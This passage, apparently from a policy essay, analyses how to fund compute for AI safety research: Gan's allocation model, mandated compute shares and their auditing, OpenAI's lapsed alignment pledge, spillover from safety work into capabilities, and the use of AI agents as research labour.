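The companies have most of the compute, so a large increase in safety research probably has to come from them. Gan built a mathematical model of where a company should find the compute for that increase. Gan assumed a single company that starts by giving 50 per cent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Anthropic's disclosures suggest a similar share for safety but a smaller one for paying customers.

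The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. The company's compute doubles every six months. A regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but won't let customers lose more than a set amount of service or let any new level of ability arrive more than 12 months late.

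Safety researchers build up knowledge, which makes every later model less dangerous. Relative to its normal speed, this knowledge grows at the following rate:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The first half needs no dedicated compute and includes what a company learns by studying models that customers already use. The second half is proportional to the square root of safety's share, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent makes knowledge grow about 21 per cent faster.

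Any extra safety compute must come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers reduces their service during the 18 months but does not delay any new models. Taking it from capabilities research delays better models. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare for each level of ability, but the company also spends longer running models that are already dangerous.

Delay also postpones the day when the company can stop capabilities research and give its chips to customers. Whether this matters depends on how many of those chips customers could use right away. In Gan's baseline, only customers should give up compute if they could use at least 63.5 per cent of the company's compute when development ends. Otherwise delay does them little harm, and some compute should be taken from capabilities research as well.

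The answer can change if capabilities research already takes a very large share of compute, because losing one percentage point then slows it less. Gan finds that once this share exceeds 64 per cent, extra safety compute should come from capabilities research, regardless of how many chips customers could use. Anthropic's stock-market filing implies that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. Based on these figures, Gan concludes that capabilities research should give up the compute. But the 73 per cent also covers free users and internal work, so the share for capabilities research alone could be below 64 per cent.

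The model also gives probabilities of catastrophe, which are easy to misread. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value of their service during the period, safety's share can rise to 14.8 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. Doing more of the safety work early in the period lowers it to 51 per cent.

These results are for one scenario. The starting risk of 75 per cent is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause lowered the risk to 40 per cent, another judgement from the same example. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the best policy lowers it to 14 per cent. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and the dangers stay the same, the risk without the policy is 97.9 per cent, and raising safety's share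 to 14.5 per cent lowers it by about one percentage point. The model is more useful for comparing ways to pay for safety research than for judging how dangerous AI is.

Gan's model does not include a public funder. A government that brings its own chips would be a third source of safety compute, and it would not take anything from customers or cause delays, but it would add very little. If the company had as much compute as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, 5 per cent of Isambard-AI would raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 5.016 per cent. By Gan's formula, knowledge would then grow 0.08 per cent faster, or 1.6 per cent faster if the whole machine were used.

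This calculation treats a chip-hour at a university as equal to one inside the company. The university's could be worth less, because outsiders can't work on the newest models, or more, because they can test ideas that a company would ignore. The calculation also leaves out the value of independent checks on a company, because it counts all knowledge as a single stock. Still, each public chip-hour would have to produce more than ten times as much knowledge as a company's for the 5 per cent share to speed up learning by even 1 per cent.

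Gan's results on timing are more encouraging for a small programme that can start soon. Safety knowledge gained early protects against all later risks, and in the best version of the policy, safety research starts with more than a third of the company's compute and its share then falls in stages. A few thousand chips next year may therefore be more useful than a much larger machine in 2030 to a government that expects AI to advance quickly.

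### Reserving a share of company compute

One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17,000 H100s, three times the size of Isambard-AI, the most powerful computer in Britain. A rule that moved one percent of a large company's compute to safety would therefore shift the balance more than giving safety researchers Isambard-AI. The reserved amount would also grow with the company's compute.

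According to Gan, one option the AI Futures Project lists is to reserve at least 70 per cent of compute for customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities. In 2024 a group of prominent AI researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to monitoring and independent audits but does not set aside compute for safety research.

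OpenAI made the best-known voluntary promise in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible within a year, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything near 20 per cent.

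The wording would have weakened the pledge even if OpenAI had kept it. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not of what it would have later. If it had 100,000 chips at that date, set 20,000 aside for four years, and then tripled its total every year, the 20,000 would be 0.7 per cent of its 2.7 million chips by July 2026. A share that a company recalculates every quarter would not shrink this way.

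A legal minimum would be harder to abandon than a promise, but someone would have to check how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job, classify it as capabilities or other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures, and each company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities work.

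Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to confirm that a company has cut capabilities research from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent. It is much less useful for checking a safety share of about 5 per cent, because the error could be as large as the share. A minimum safety share of 25 per cent would be easier to verify than one of 7 per cent.

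They worry most that a company might cheat by misclassifying capabilities work or by moving it to computers that the audit doesn't cover, which could include public machines. If a government limited capabilities research inside companies but kept giving university groups computing time for any topic, some companies would have a reason to move work to academic partners. A country with both policies would need to audit its own supercomputers too.

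Companies are beginning to report some of the necessary figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of the measures the company will report. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams so they can monitor these measures. It does not yet track compute in a way that would satisfy a strict rule, since its filing describes planning its chips as one pool rather than by individual workload.

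Even with more accurate logs, a company subject to a fixed share would still choose which safety questions to study, and might prefer those that improve its products or produce reassuring results. Minimum shares in the genome programme also tended to become maximums. A public programme controls far fewer chips, but it can give them to researchers who have no reason to please the company.

Governments could combine the two approaches. Requiring OpenAI to lend 0.1 per cent of its compute to independent researchers would give them the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, about six times the reserved share of Isambard-AI. A levy would let the researchers choose where to spend the money. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of a tax on GPUs to fund safety research. One per cent of Anthropic's current spending on compute would be about $400 million a year, more than ten times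 the total budget of the UK's Alignment Project.

### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

All these estimates assume that compute used for safety research improves only safety. In practice, many methods improve both safety and capabilities, as training on human preferences has done. An interpretability tool that locates the cause of a false answer can help a developer make the model safer, more accurate or both.

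*Safetywashing*, a 2024 Center for AI Safety study of many language models, combined each model's scores on standard ability tests into one capabilities score and measured how closely it tracked results on safety tests. Where the two rose together, as they often did, a developer could improve the safety score just by training a larger model, then describe the result as progress on safety. Other results, such as those on knowledge useful for making weapons, got worse as models improved. *Safetywashing* argues that the field should concentrate on safety properties that don't improve by themselves as models become more capable.

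The correlation between safety scores and general ability is a good reason not to judge a public programme by rising safety scores. It is weaker evidence that working on those safety problems speeds up capabilities, because larger models can do better at everything even if no safety project helped to build them. The pattern may also have changed since 2024, because developers now train and test models as agents that carry out long tasks. A government that refused to fund work on any safety property that correlates with ability would neglect some faults that matter, such as false medical advice.

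Some overlap between safety and capabilities research helps safety methods spread. Companies readily adopt a method that improves their products, but may avoid one that makes a model slower or less capable unless a law requires it. Suppose one method halves the rate of a dangerous fault but makes the model worse, so only companies that serve a tenth of all users adopt it. Another cuts the rate by only a fifth but makes the model better, so every company adopts it. Across all users, the first method reduces the fault rate by 5 per cent and the second by 20 per cent. The second might still be the worse choice if it speeds up the arrival of more dangerous models.

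How much spillover a programme can tolerate depends on whether the benefit to capabilities comes from its chips or from its findings. In some versions of his model, Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capabilities compute. Suppose safety's share doubles from 5 to 10 per cent using outside chips, so capabilities research keeps its 50 per cent. Safety knowledge then grows about 21 per cent faster and capabilities research speeds up by 1 per cent, so safety keeps nearly all its relative gain.

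A finding can do much more for capabilities, because every company can apply it to all of its chips. Suppose a public programme makes safety research 10 per cent faster, and one of its projects discovers a training method that makes models more predictable but also achieves the same results with 17 per cent less compute. Each chip then does the work of about 1.21 chips. In Gan's model, the speed of capabilities research rises with the square root of its compute, so capabilities research also becomes 10 per cent faster (√1.21 = 1.1). Although every project it funded was sincere safety research, the programme has not changed the relative pace of safety and capabilities research.

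The Alignment Project award to Silverstein and Ganguli could lead to a finding of this kind. A funder can't easily predict which projects will have such results, and can't identify them afterwards by counting GPU-hours.

Gan's work suggests that learning about spillover, meaning whether safety research also advances capabilities, could be especially valuable. He considered a regulator who must fix the shares of compute before knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is correct. At worst, the best fixed rule left the risk of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would have. Learning about spillover eliminated this loss, while learning whether safety research was unproductive left the worst case unchanged. Spillover matters in his model because it changes how much delay and lost service a rule causes, and so how much safety research the regulator can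 support.

In Gan's model, if safety and capabilities research both became 10 per cent faster, the risk would fall slightly, because the company would spend less time with each dangerous AI model before reaching the end of the period. But Gan's model leaves out that governments and the public would have less time to respond to each new AI model.

### Agents as research labour

Most of the evidence suggests that safety research is short of people, especially experienced people, more than chips. That was a good argument for paying salaries instead of buying GPUs, but AI agents weaken it because compute can now provide some of the labour as well as run the experiments.

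OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the March figure of 23 per cent. Results varied greatly by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

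Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, IT之家 reports. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude models did much of the assessment, so the exact figure warrants some caution.

This labour is expensive. OpenAI puts its median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, about as much as the average Alignment Project grant for an entire project. The 2.4 million chip-hours from Isambard-AI would cover ten such researchers. List prices overstate what the use costs OpenAI, but an academic would have to pay close to list price for the same models. Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of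 this use has recently been growing so fast that any figure will soon be out of date.

Safety research is shortest of mentors who can tell newcomers which experiments are worth running, and agents can't yet replace them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, agents at OpenAI mainly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and monitored experiments, and did little high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Agents could provide the coding and infrastructure help that university interpretability groups lack when they try to run a very large model.

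How a safety group should divide its compute between agents and experiments depends on how much work the agents can do. Suppose a group of ten people doubles its compute. By Tadepalli's formula, in which labour counts for slightly more than compute, using all the extra compute for experiments raises output by 37 per cent. If the group instead uses half of the extra compute to run agents that do the work of five people, output rises by 50 per cent. If those agents do the work of only one person, output rises by 26 per cent. Agents are the better use of that half once they do the work of about three people.

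Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August as use of coding agents grew, but eWeek notes that available compute also rose substantially, so the results don't show how much the agents added. A public programme could test this by randomly assigning grant winners either agent credits or GPU-hours of the same value and comparing what each group finished.

Such a programme would need to change what it offers. Researchers can use GPU-hours on a public machine to run agents built on open-weight models, but these models are some months behind the best closed ones. Credits for closed models would give researchers stronger agents, but would also send public money to AI companies and make the programme depend on their terms. For a team that tests one of those companies' products, open-weight agents may be the better choice even though they are weaker.

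Capabilities researchers have the same agents and far more compute to run them on. EconoTimes reports that in the week when safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute, AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent. When people did nearly all the research, a field with few chips could partly make up for the shortage by attracting talented people. As agents do more of the work, a field's share of research labour will move closer to its share of compute. Agents therefore make public compute more useful to each safety researcher who gets it, but make it harder for safety research to keep pace with companies that have thousands of times as many chips.
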